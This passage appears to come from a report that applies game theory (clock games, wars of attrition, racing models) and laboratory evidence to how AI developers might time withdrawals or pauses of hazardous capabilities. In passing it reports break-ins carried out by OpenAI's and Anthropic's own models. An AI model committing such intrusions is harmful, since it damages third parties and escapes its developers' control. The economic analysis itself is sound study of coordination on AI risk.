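The game has *I* players, each holding one asset, and it ends when *K* of them have sold. The price at time *t* is *e*^(*gt*), so it grows at rate *g* throughout. The asset's true value grows with the price until a random date *t*₀, then stops growing. The chance of this happening in each period is *λ*, which must be smaller than *g* for waiting to be worthwhile. Each player gets a private signal that *t*₀ has passed, at a random moment between *t*₀ and *t*₀ + *η*. A player who sells in time gets the current price. Everyone still holding the asset when the game ends gets only its true value, *e*^(*gt*₀).

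Suppose that all the others sell a fixed time *τ* (tau) after their signals. A player who has also waited *τ* must decide whether to sell now or hold on a little longer. By holding on she gains growth at rate *g*. She risks that the *K*th of her rivals sells first, which happens at some rate *h* per period. Let *A* be the true value she expects, as a fraction of the price at the moment of her signal, if the game ends just then. The price has since grown by a factor *e*^(*gτ*), so a crash would now cost her a share 1 − *A* × *e*^(−*gτ*) of it. In equilibrium the gain and the risk balance:

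*g* = *h*(1 − *A* × *e*^(−*gτ*)), and therefore *τ* = (1/*g*) × ln[*A* / (1 − *g*/*h*)].

Neither *h* nor *A* depends on when a player receives the signal, so every player waits the same amount of time after receiving it. All of this wait is strategic delay, because the player already knows the asset is overpriced.

In the main version of the experiment, six players compete for three places, the price grows by 2% a period, *λ* is 1%, and the signals arrive over 90 periods. The formulas give an *h* of about 2.7% a period and an *A* of about 0.41. At the moment of the signal, a crash would cost the player 59% of the price. The expected loss from waiting is 2.7% of that, or 1.6% a period, which is less than the 2% growth, so she waits. The share she would lose in a crash grows as the price rises. After 23 periods it is 74%, the expected loss reaches 2% a period, and she sells.

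If the signals arrive over only 50 periods, the delay falls to about 5 periods. A player who knows roughly when the others got their signals also knows roughly when they will sell, so she can sell just before them. The others reason the same way, and each tries to sell first. In the formula, this raises *h*, the risk that rivals end the game, from 2.7% to 4.5% a period.

Players wait longer when there are more places, and less when there are more rivals for the same places. If the six players are replaced by a large crowd with places for half of them, the wait falls from 23 periods to between 19 and 20. The effect is modest at these settings, but it suggests that a few large AI developers would wait longer than many small ones.

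When players can see each other sell, the first sale makes it common knowledge that the price is too high. Before that sale, each informed player knows this but can't be sure that the others do. After it, five players are competing for two places. If any of them planned to wait, the others would sell a moment earlier, so all five try to sell at once and chance decides which two succeed.

Making sales visible can shorten or lengthen the wait before the first sale. A player who isn't first still has a two-in-five chance of getting the high price, which makes waiting less risky. When signals are spread over 90 periods, the first seller waits less time than she would if sales were hidden, but when the signals are close enough together she waits longer. With very many players the delay disappears, since somebody is always about to sell. Brunnermeier and Morgan (2006), in *Clock Games*, an earlier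 version of the paper, stress that delay under visible moves requires players who are few or who each represent a large block of information. AI developers are few, so seeing each other's exits would probably not remove the delay before the first exit.

### What people did in the laboratory

Brunnermeier and Morgan tested the game in 2003 on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 16 sessions of 12. A computer sorted the students in each session into two markets of six and reshuffled them after every round. Most sessions had 45 rounds, and the researchers analysed only the last 25 because choices in the early rounds varied widely. The table gives times in periods of about half a second.

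| | Baseline | Compressed | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time over which signals arrive | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Can players see each other sell? | No | No | Yes |
| Sessions | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Predicted delay after the signal | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller only) |
| Observed delay, first seller | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Observed delay, third seller | 12.3 | 6.7 | |
| Predicted gap between sales | 13 | 7 | 1 |
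| Observed gap, first to second sale | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Observed gap, second to third sale | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Closer signals shortened the delay, as the theory predicts, and the difference was statistically significant for all three sellers. But in the baseline the players sold much sooner than predicted, partly because a round ends at the third sale, so the most patient players never reveal how long they would have waited. After a statistical correction for this, the average delay rose to about 17 periods in the baseline, which is still below the prediction, and 11 in the compressed sessions, which is well above the prediction for those sessions.

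When sales were visible, sellers sold closer together. The gap between the first two sales fell from 23.5 periods to 4.2, although the theory predicts that everyone reacts within a single period. The first seller's delay hardly changed, at 6.6 periods against 7.0. The theory predicts that this delay falls from 23 periods to 14, but that prediction is shaky because the 2008 paper gives two conflicting formulas for the delay. One yields the 14 periods in the table, and the other yields about 18.

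Some players did things the theory rules out. In more than 10% of baseline and observable rounds, three players had sold before the asset was overpriced. Players also waited less when the signal came late in a round, because the price was already high by then. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that these players sold once their gain was big enough to satisfy them. In their slides for *Clock Games*, they add risk aversion as a possible cause, since a late crash costs more.

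In her doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Three Experimental Studies of Reward and Decision Making*, Kang (2010) found a flaw in the Berkeley design. The computer grouped players by the order in which they logged in for each round, so people who were always quick may have kept meeting each other. Players may also have been adjusting to each other's mistakes. Kang avoided both problems by giving each of her 63 subjects five computer rivals that followed the equilibrium strategy. The subjects knew that the computers would keep to one strategy but didn't know what it was.

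Each subject played 100 rounds, with a predicted delay of 21 periods. In half the rounds they sold in real time, as in Berkeley. In the other half the computer told them at the start when their signal would arrive, and they committed to a selling time. The subjects waited less than predicted in both kinds of round, and least in real time, although in theory the two kinds should produce the same delay.

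The advance commitments show every player's intentions, including those of players whose round would have ended before they acted. The average planned delay was 19.2 periods and the median 16.8, still somewhat short of the predicted 21. Planned delays were indistinguishable from the prediction among subjects recruited at the University of California, Los Angeles, but fell below it among those at Caltech. Much of the shortfall in the real-time figures may therefore come from time pressure and missing data. Kang and Camerer (2018), in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*, measured anxiety through skin conductance and found that it went with the shorter delays in real-time play, which supports the time-pressure explanation.

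*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, a Caltech working paper that seems to describe the same experiment as Kang's thesis, reports that delays grew longer, toward the equilibrium, as the subjects gained experience. The subjects were learning that waiting earned more. AI developers have not had dozens of rounds to practise, so if they are playing a clock game, their first exits may come sooner than the theory implies and later ones may take longer. Students playing for about $15 are weak evidence for this, though, and a company's decisions pass through committees and lawyers who may not feel half-second pressure at all.

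### Which game would AI developers be playing?

In a clock game, players who leave early avoid the crash and those who leave late bear the losses, whereas in an AI withdrawal the last firm to leave may win the customers. Which outcome occurs depends on facts about blame, customer switching and revenue that a firm could in principle measure.

Suppose one firm leaves first. Let *R* be the value of its customers, and *w* the share of them who switch to the remaining firm and stay with it. Let *p* be the chance that the harm occurs while the remaining firm is the only one selling, and *B* the extra blame it would then bear. The advantage of leaving second is roughly *v* = *wR* − *pB*.

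Suppose *R* is 100, *w* is 70%, *p* is 2% and *B* is 500. Then *v* is 60, as in the standoff above, and the first exit takes 15 days on average. If *p*, the chance of harm, rises to 10%, *v* falls to 20 and the average wait to 5 days. At 14%, *v* is zero, and above that each firm would rather leave first, which ends the war of attrition. The numbers are made up, but the example illustrates how the same two firms can move from one situation to the other as the danger grows.

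#### Blame

Some blame falls on a firm whether it leaves first or last, as it did after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models. Such blame makes each day of staying worse for the firm but doesn't change the advantage of leaving second, so in a war of attrition it shortens the standoff. For *B* to be large, the public would have to blame a firm more *because* the others had already left. That is plausible if the rivals publicly called the capability too dangerous when they left, since a firm that kept selling it could hardly claim ignorance. The case for extra blame would be weaker if the rivals had left quietly.

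#### Switching

Customers matter to this calculation only if they stay. A business that already uses several companies' models through the same software can switch in an afternoon and switch back as quickly, which keeps *w* low. The gain lasts if the business signs a long contract or rebuilds its products around the new supplier. Counting the customers who went to OpenAI when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June, and those who returned when it was restored, would give a first estimate of *w*.

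*R* depends on how much of a firm's business relies on the hazardous capability, so total company revenue is a poor guide to it. IBM had little facial recognition revenue to lose in 2020, so it gave up little by withdrawing first. Clearview AI, which specialized in facial recognition, had much more at stake and stayed in the market. The two companies may have faced different strategic games even if they saw the same danger.

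#### Revenue while waiting

The war of attrition also assumes that both firms lose money every day they hold out. If the capability earns more than it costs, *c* is negative and neither firm has a reason to concede, however long the other stays. The random exit rate *c*/*v* then has no meaning, and only an outside force or a change in the costs would end the sales. OpenAI said that its September pause harmed it competitively, which fits this case better than a war of attrition because the harm came from stopping rather than from carrying on. But that pause covered development work, not a product that customers already had.

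If revenue grew daily, the situation would be closer to a clock game, in which the reward for waiting keeps rising. But a clock game must also have an event that ends it. In the bubble model, the exits themselves cause the crash because the market can absorb only so many sellers. Exits by AI developers have no such automatic effect, though a second or third might prompt the government to ban the capability or turn public opinion against the remaining firms. If the crash is instead an accident, which can happen however many firms have left, the fear that rivals will leave first no longer limits the delay, and closer signals would lose the effect they had in the laboratory.

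The limits that firms placed on facial recognition in June 2020 look most like a clock game in which players can see each other's moves. Three firms pulled back within four days, roughly as the theory predicts after one firm moves, but the protests could explain equally well why they acted so close together.

The disclosures of 2026 were more spread out than in the clock game, where everyone would have followed at once. Anthropic, Meta and Google published theirs 9, 15 and 59 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. But the model assumes that everyone can act immediately, and Anthropic first had to search its records. Google's delay would be evidence against the model only if Google already knew in July about its own breaches.

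Another difference is that a seller in Brunnermeier and Morgan's game can never come back, while an AI developer can restore a model within weeks, as Anthropic did. Abreu and Brunnermeier's version is closer to the AI case because its traders can buy back in. If their result about failed attempts carries over, firms that heeded a call to withdraw and saw too few others join would conclude that their rivals were not ready and would start selling again.

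The models also differ in how willing the firms should be to coordinate. Two firms in a war of attrition use up the prize by fighting over it, so both gain from anything that quickly settles who leaves first. Traders in a bubble profit from their lack of synchronisation, which Abreu and Brunnermeier call a blessing from the traders' point of view. An AI developer in the traders' position would have a reason to resist arrangements that warn everyone at the same moment. OpenAI's November complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards suggests that it would welcome such arrangements, but it could make that complaint whether or not it wanted to coordinate. Whether OpenAI promptly passes its own warnings on to rivals when it could have kept selling would be better evidence.

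## How far do rivals go when each learns late that the other has stopped?

In the war of attrition and the clock game, waiting costs money but doesn't make the product more dangerous. AI developers that delay stopping work on a capability can make it more dangerous with each further step. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Racing to Ruin*. They start from remarks that Hassabis and Amodei made at Davos and ask why firms that would both prefer to stop might carry on. The results below come from the August revision of the paper, which was first released in July.

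Two firms develop the same technology at the same constant speed. Either can stop at any time but can't restart, and after stopping it keeps earning from what it has built. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster can strike that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends only on how advanced the leader is, so one firm stopping doesn't reduce the danger if the other continues.

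While the hazard is low, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. When it is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops too. As the hazard rises, two firms that each gained by continuing can therefore reach a point where they need only coordinate to stop.

### The ceiling and the floor

Assume for now that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose a firm is level with its rival, and the rival will stay where it is. If the firm develops for a short time *dt*, its profit rises permanently by a proportion *G* × *dt*. With probability *λ* × *dt*, where *λ* (lambda) is the hazard rate, the disaster wipes out all its future profit. The firm should therefore continue as long as *G* is greater than *λ*. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the gain and the loss are both proportions of the same future profit. The ceiling is the level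 of technology at which *G* has fallen to *λ*.

Assuming that a rival stands still is optimistic, because a real rival would also advance and take back part of the gain. If one firm stops at the ceiling, the other sees that its rival is now standing still and stops as well. Either firm can therefore end the race there. Neither can do better by going on, because the gain would no longer justify the risk even if the rival stood still. The argument also works for more than two firms.

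The floor is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms can't stop together before the floor, because each would rather wait an instant, see the other stop and carry on alone for a while. The leader therefore ends up between the floor and the ceiling in every equilibrium.

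In the paper's main example, the firms compete for shares of a market. Each firm's prize grows with its own technology *x* at a rate *β* (beta). Its share of that prize is *e*^(*γx*) divided by the sum of the same expression for both firms, where *γ* (gamma) measures how strongly customers favour the better product. The hazard rate is *λ*₀ × *e*^(*κx*), where *κ* (kappa) is the rate at which the hazard grows with *x*. Here *β* is 0.3, *γ* is 1, *λ*₀ is 0.2 and *κ* is 0.4.

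When the firms are level, each has half the market and advancing raises its share at a proportional rate of *γ*/2, so *G* is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The ceiling is where the hazard rate, 0.2 × *e*^(0.4*x*), equals 0.8, which gives *x* = 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.47. A monopolist already holds most of the market and has less left to win, so its *G* is only 0.3 + 1/(*e*^*x* + 1). Setting that equal to the hazard rate gives a floor of about 1.91.

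Both firms would be better off if they could commit to stopping together even before the floor. Neither gains market share when they advance side by side, so the only gain to weigh against the hazard is the 0.3 from the growing prize, and the best common stopping point is 2.5 × ln 1.5, or about 1.01. Adding up the hazard rate up to each point gives the chance of disaster.

| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
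|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

At these settings there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop exactly at the ceiling. Two rational firms with a perfect view of each other then run a 78% risk, compared with 22% under a binding agreement. The whole difference comes from rivalry, because all three stopping points are 1.01 when *γ* is zero. Visible stopping prevents an endless race, but each firm still gains from getting ahead.

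If customers favour the better product much more strongly (*γ* above about 1.8), then in one equilibrium the firms stop one after the other, both below the ceiling. The firm that stops second soon holds most of the market and has little left to win, so it stops fairly early. The firm that stops first accepts a smaller share in return for less danger.

All of this assumes that both firms know the hazard rate and agree on it. If one firm thinks the danger is half what the other thinks, they have different ceilings, and the more worried firm can't count on the other to follow it.

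### When the news arrives late

AI developers often learn late that a rival has stopped, as they did with the training pauses of summer 2026. Fudenberg and Koh add an observation lag of random length, with an average of 1/*ω* (omega), so a larger *ω* means faster news. When the news arrives, a developer learns that its rival has stopped but not when. Until then, it cannot tell whether the rival is still developing or has already stopped.

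During the lag, the firm that stopped loses profit to its rival, which draws ahead, and still faces the danger created by the rival's progress. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is not worthwhile against a rival that will continue until it learns that the other has stopped. It is then an equilibrium for neither firm ever to stop, in which case disaster is certain to come eventually. Even with such a long lag, there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

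A simpler version of the model shows how late firms must learn that a rival has stopped for the delay to matter. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate *α* (alpha) of 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate *β*, redefined here, of 25% a year. The discount rate *r* is 10% a year. The hazard rate *λ* is constant at 1 a year, so a race ends in disaster after one year on average. The rates come from the paper, but its unit of time is treated as a year only for convenience. Because *λ* is greater than *α*, the ceiling is zero, and firms that could observe each other would stop immediately.

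If both firms stop now, each gets the equivalent of 1/*r* = 10 years of its current profit. If both race until the disaster, each gets 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*), or 1.18 years' worth. A firm that stops alone, and whose rival never responds, gets 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*), or 0.74 years' worth. Stopping first therefore risks 0.44 years' worth of profit for a chance to gain nearly 9. It is worthwhile if *ω* is above *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) = 1/15, meaning that the rival takes less than 15 years on average to learn of the stop. Stopping first can therefore be worthwhile even when the lag is so long that the rival has only about a 6% chance of hearing the news before the disaster.

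When the danger is this severe, learning late that a rival has stopped is by itself a weak reason to keep racing. The reason is stronger if the firms are more impatient, gain more from their own progress or face a smaller hazard.

Faster news rules out the endless race, but each firm still wants to stop second, because the second firm advances while the other stands still and keeps that lead permanently. Beyond the ceiling, the race resembles a war of attrition in which the prize is the lead gained during one lag. With the numbers above and fast news, the prize is worth about 7.5/*ω* years of profit, and each further year of joint racing costs about 7.5 years of profit. Holding out for much longer than the average lag of 1/*ω* years is therefore not worthwhile.

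That estimate is rough, but Fudenberg and Koh also prove an upper limit on how far the firms overshoot the ceiling on average, and it holds in every equilibrium. With these numbers, the limit is 1/*ω* + 14/(*ω* − 18.8) years. When the lag is short, the limit is of order 1/*ω*, so halving the lag roughly halves the limit. With an average lag of one day, the limit is about 16 days.

A two-week lag, about how late the public learned of OpenAI's August pause, gives an upper limit on the delay of about two years, which is too long to be reassuring if the disaster is expected in one. This limit is a worst case, so the true delay may be far shorter. The result gives no limit for lags longer than about 19 days. It also doesn't cover the market-share example, because the hazard rate there grows without bound.

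### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever it learns. In the July version, they used the word "trust" for a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

Two rational firms can stop together at a known moment without checking on each other, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow once it learns of this. Either way, a firm faces the same loss, from 1.18 to 0.74, if its rival never stops. With the numbers above and an average lag of two years, levels of trust fall into three zones.

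| Chance each firm gives to its rival being rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

In the middle zone, a joint stop works if both firms expect it, but neither would stop first. In the top zone, stopping first becomes worthwhile, which makes an endless race less likely. Let *ℓ* be the odds that the rival is rational, and *ℓ** the odds at the top zone's lower edge, here 0.21. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (*ℓ**/*ℓ*)². If each firm gives the other an even chance of being rational, *ℓ* is 1 and the bound is 4.4%. That bound applies only if both firms are in fact rational. If either is the type that never stops, the disaster comes whatever the other does.

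Shortening the lag before each firm learns that the other has stopped can make the outcome worse, unless the lag becomes short enough. Suppose two firms each give the other an 8.3% chance of being rational. If the average lag is longer than about 2.3 years, they can stop together, because a firm that waited for proof would spend too long racing in danger after its rival had stopped. Below 2.3 years, that period is short enough that each firm prefers to wait, so they no longer stop together. A firm benefits from stopping first only if the lag is below about 7 months. At lags between 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

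Of the forms of exit described earlier, faster news undermines withdrawal on a fixed date and helps sequential withdrawal. With these numbers, though, it does harm only when the lag starts out longer than about 13 months, which is more plausible for secret research than for products on sale. When the lag is already shorter than that, faster news only reduces the trust the firms need, towards a minimum of about 4.7%.

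Another reason the firms need little trust is that racing is much worse than stopping in this example. They would need more trust if the hazard were smaller or if they disagreed about it.

### Firms that can pause and resume

A real developer that stops training can start again. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), models this by letting each firm choose any speed from zero to one and change it at will. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than one. The disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. Pausing leaves a firm's capability unchanged, so a firm that is ahead of safety research stays dangerous until the research catches up.

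Two firms that start level with safety can *pace*, advancing at safety's speed, *g*, without risk, or race at full speed. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each firm's progress reduces the other's profit. If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. These two rates are the cutoffs for the hazard of racing, which the paper expresses as a constant rate. With the same *α* and *β* as before, and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 12.5% and 25% a year.

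If the hazard is below 12.5%, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing even if the other races too. Between 12.5% and 25%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above 25%, only pacing is an equilibrium, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

The middle range resembles the first game in this reference, in which both firms prefer joint withdrawal but neither wants to withdraw alone. At a hazard of 20% and a discount rate of 30%, pacing is worth 5.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 4. A firm can't secure the better outcome by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up was safer for a short period but lost its lead, and it earned 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with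 0.3448 from racing straight away.

The firms can hold each other to pacing by threatening that both will race forever if either ever stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range this works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. But the equilibrium conditions don't account for the fact that both firms would gain from forgiving a breach and pacing again, and a firm that expected to be forgiven would have less to fear from the threat.

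The threat also depends on catching a breach in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that see only each other's released models, which appear some time after the firms build them. A firm can then race in secret during that lag and keep its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. The firms can tolerate only a short lag when the danger slightly outweighs the profit from racing, and a longer one as the danger grows. With the numbers above, they can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 3 months at a hazard of 13% a year, 8 months at 14%, and 4.5 years at 20%.

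In this model, shorter lags never hurt, because they reveal a breach sooner, which the rival can punish, and because neither firm suspects the other of being unable to stop. In the first model, news can only confirm that a firm has stopped, and its rival may delay its own stop to wait for that confirmation. Letting outsiders such as the embedded evaluators see unreleased models would therefore help firms that already pace and trust each other, but it is less certain to help firms that don't.

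### What one firm's restraint achieves

Neither paper estimates how much danger one firm removes by slowing down alone, but Gan (2026) does, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for a hypothetical race between three laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to research on new capabilities. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

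When the three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%.

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, together with the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories would choose that share. The 69 months is the model's result, but it depends on these inputs and several other assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months, that safety knowledge builds up steadily, and that the danger ends when the period does.

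The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which almost halts it at first. By month 69, however, total computing power has grown roughly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than three times as much as half of the starting total.

The gap between 18 and 69 months arises because a racing laboratory requires a larger reduction in hazard before it accepts another month's delay. Delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month if it lowers the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points: 0.25 because it discounts the future, 0.5 because it ignores the danger it imposes on the other two, and 7.5 because not waiting gives it a better chance of the prize. The last figure is so large because Gan fitted the contest to an assumed fast race, so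 it isn't independent evidence that commercial rivalry drives real developers.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one is restrained | Risk if all follow the rule | Part of the rule's benefit that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, this removes a little over a quarter of the danger that the rule would remove. Its two rivals slow down in response, from 50% to 35%, but if the prize were smaller relative to what each laboratory earns anyway, they would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

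If the common rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, it lowers the risk only to 47%. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the unlimited rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. If the full-speed race would take less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads the laboratories to choose the 50% share, so the calibration fails.

Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to place on this scale, because the laboratories in Gan's model keep the same research share throughout and can't pause and resume. The table is more useful as evidence that one firm's restraint can leave most of a shared danger in place than as an estimate of what any real pause achieved.

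Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out. Their findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### Where a rollback would matter

All three papers are about halting or slowing development, and in none of them can a firm give up a capability it already has. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm would have no reason to, because the danger comes only from advancing, and once both firms have stopped they can safely keep selling what they have built. But a cyber model that attackers are already using would remain dangerous even if both firms stopped advancing.

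In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up, as does part of the danger in Gan's model. A rollback could end it sooner.

The second paper's formulas can be extended to roughly estimate the stakes. In this example, two firms are equally advanced, and both are half a year of full-speed development ahead of safety research. The hazard is 20% a year, and the other numbers are those used above for that paper. If both firms pause, safety research needs a year to catch up, and there is an 18% chance that the disaster happens first. If both return to an earlier version that safety research can handle, the danger ends immediately, and each firm's profit drops by about 12% at first. Each firm then develops at the pace of safety research, and a firm that paused instead does the same once safety research has caught up. The table shows what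 each choice is worth to a firm, in years of current profit, if switching versions costs nothing.

| | Rival rolls back | Rival only pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rolls back | 5.04 | 4.15 |
| Firm only pauses | 4.31 | 4.25 |

A firm that rolls back alone loses profit without reducing the danger, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. Each firm therefore has a reason not to go first. But neither would gain by outlasting the other, because a firm does best to follow as soon as its rival has rolled back.

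## Does delay persist when no one gains from waiting?

Most of the delay in the models so far comes from rivalry, which disappears if every firm gets the same payoff from every outcome. But firms may still withdraw late because they don't know whether the alarm is true, whether the others have heard it, or whether the others would follow.

### How much private gain is too much?

The following example is original to this report and redefines the letters used earlier. *N* firms sell the same hazardous capability. They learn of the hazard on different days, and none can see when the others learned of it or left the market. Each is equally likely to be the last to learn. The hazard costs every firm *h* a day until the last one leaves, and a firm that stays earns *g* a day.

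Suppose all the firms plan to leave the same number of days after learning. A firm that stays one more day gains *g* for certain. It prolongs the hazard only if it is the last to leave, which has probability 1/*N*, so it loses *h*/*N* on average from the extra day. It stays if *g* is greater than *h*/*N*.

If *g* is zero, a firm gains nothing by waiting the extra day and may lose something. Whatever delay the firms had planned, each would rather withdraw a little sooner, so the planned delay shrinks to zero. This requires no agreement, and no firm has to know when the others heard.

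Now let *h* be 100 and *g* be 15. With six firms, each loses 16.7 on average by staying an extra day, more than the 15 it gains, so they all leave immediately. With seven, the average loss is 14.3, so they wait. The same is true every later day, so the seven firms never leave, although each is losing 100 a day to gain 15. Giving each firm a different leaving date doesn't help. The seven chances of being last add up to 1, so at least one firm has a chance of 1/7 or less, and that firm would rather stay longer.

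In *Co-operation and Timing*, Morris (1995) proved a general version of this. Each of *N* players loses *c* while working and gains *k* only while everyone works. The players' clocks start at slightly different moments, and no player can see the others' clocks or actions. If *c*/*k* is at most 1/*N*, there is an equilibrium in which everyone always works. If *c*/*k* is higher, nobody ever works in any equilibrium. In a withdrawal, *c* is the income a firm gives up and *k* is its relief from the hazard.

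The proof begins with the earliest clock reading at which any player would start work. When a player's clock shows that time, the others will be working only if their clocks show the same time or later. The chance of that is at most 1/*N*, which is too low to make working worthwhile, so the player waits, and that reading cannot be the earliest. A gap of a microsecond between the clocks therefore prevents cooperation as completely as a gap of a month. If the clocks agreed perfectly, everyone working would be an equilibrium for any number of players.

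A microsecond probably doesn't matter this much to real companies. Since people do coordinate in practice, Morris concluded that their ability to see and respond to each other's actions must be what makes it possible. I find the 1/*N* condition more useful as a warning that a little rivalry can bring the delay back. Two firms that can't see each other's exits leave promptly unless each gains more from staying than half the harm it suffers from the hazard. With ten firms, the threshold falls to a tenth.

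### When leaving alone does harm

So far the first exit has done no harm, but in the first game in this reference, a lone withdrawal hurt both firms. To include this harm, suppose there are two firms, neither earns anything by staying, and both lose an extra *k* a day while only one has left.

If the firms can't see each other leave, then all leaving together and none leaving are both equilibria, as in that game. The second is an equilibrium because a rival wouldn't know to follow a firm that left alone.

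The economist Andrew McLennan, in work on voting, showed that when players have identical payoffs, their best joint plan is always an equilibrium. If one firm could do better by changing its part of the plan, all of them would do better, so the plan would not have been the best. But the firms may fail to settle on that plan. It is also only the best plan given what each firm can observe, and it may be slow.

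If the rival sees the first exit and follows after *L* days, a firm that leaves first loses (*h* + *k*)*L*. If neither firm leaves first, the hazard lasts *R* days and each firm loses *hR*. Leaving first is therefore worthwhile when (*h* + *k*)*L* is less than *hR*. With *h* = 1, *k* = 4 and *R* = 50, the rival must follow in less than 10 days.

Those 10 days have to cover the observation lag, the rival's decision and the time its withdrawal takes to work. OpenAI needed about two days for the last two steps when it rolled back GPT-4o, which would leave eight days for the rival to learn of the first exit. If the first firm waited two weeks to announce its exit, as OpenAI did with its August training pause, leaving first would not be worthwhile at these settings.

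Adding firms makes the condition stricter if each firm waits for the one before it to leave. With six firms, the first to leave waits through five response times in a row, so each must be under 2 days. If the other five all respond directly to the first exit, the limit stays at 10 days.

With identical payoffs, a firm gains nothing by letting its rival withdraw first. One of them still has to go first, both lose equally while the market sees only one as having withdrawn, and waiting only adds more days of *h* before that period. A joint deadline changes this because it avoids the period. If both firms expect a ban to remove the capability everywhere in 8 days, withdrawing first is worthwhile only if the rival would follow within 1.6 days, so waiting for the ban may be the best plan for everyone.

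*Dynamic Coordination Games* (Gale, 1995) studies how long players delay when they gain from acting together and time moves in steps. When the steps are very short, every equilibrium comes close to the best outcome. With steps of a fixed length, the delay in some equilibria grows in proportion to the number of players. *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2007) explains that Gale's result depends on players seeing past actions and reasoning backwards. The last player has no reason to wait, because acting completes the benefit. The player before can rely on that, and so on back to the first. For AI developers, a step would be the time a firm needs to notice a rival's withdrawal and respond.

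### Learning of the hazard on different days

Firms that don't delay strategically can still be late as a group. Suppose six firms each learn of a hazard at a random moment over 90 days and withdraw the capability immediately. On average, the first withdraws after about 13 days and the last after about 77. If the first firm told the others straight away, it would eliminate most of that 64-day gap.

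If all firms have identical payoffs, the first to learn of a danger has every reason to tell the others. If it keeps quiet, its interests may differ from theirs, or something else, such as antitrust law, may be holding it back. Events in 2026 suggest that telling rivals can be valuable. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find breaches that had gone unnoticed since April.

### Waiting to find out whether the alarm is true

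A firm may also wait because it isn't sure that the hazard is real. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) describes players who can invest now or wait to see how many others do. Investment by others suggests that returns are good, so each player would like someone else to go first. No player gains from another's loss, and players wait only because they can learn from others' decisions without investing first.

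In the limit of their model, investment stays low for a while and then either surges or collapses. If players can respond to each other very quickly, the game ends almost at once and can end in a collapse, because each player treats the others' inaction as bad news. A collapse is no longer possible when the time between moves is longer. Beyond some number, adding players produces no more information because the extra players wait.

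If withdrawals worked the same way, a few firms would leave, and then either all the rest would follow or the alarm would die down, even if it was justified. A tenth developer would add no evidence. Chamley and Gale's result about speed conflicts with Gale's, in which fast responses remove the delay. But the players in Gale's game know what they stand to gain, while those in Chamley and Gale's are trying to find out.

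Chamley and Gale's players do not fully share a common interest, because the first to invest gives the others useful information and gets nothing for it. A firm that shared its rivals' payoffs would count their benefit as its own. It could also send them its evidence, which would be easier than informing them by withdrawing a product.

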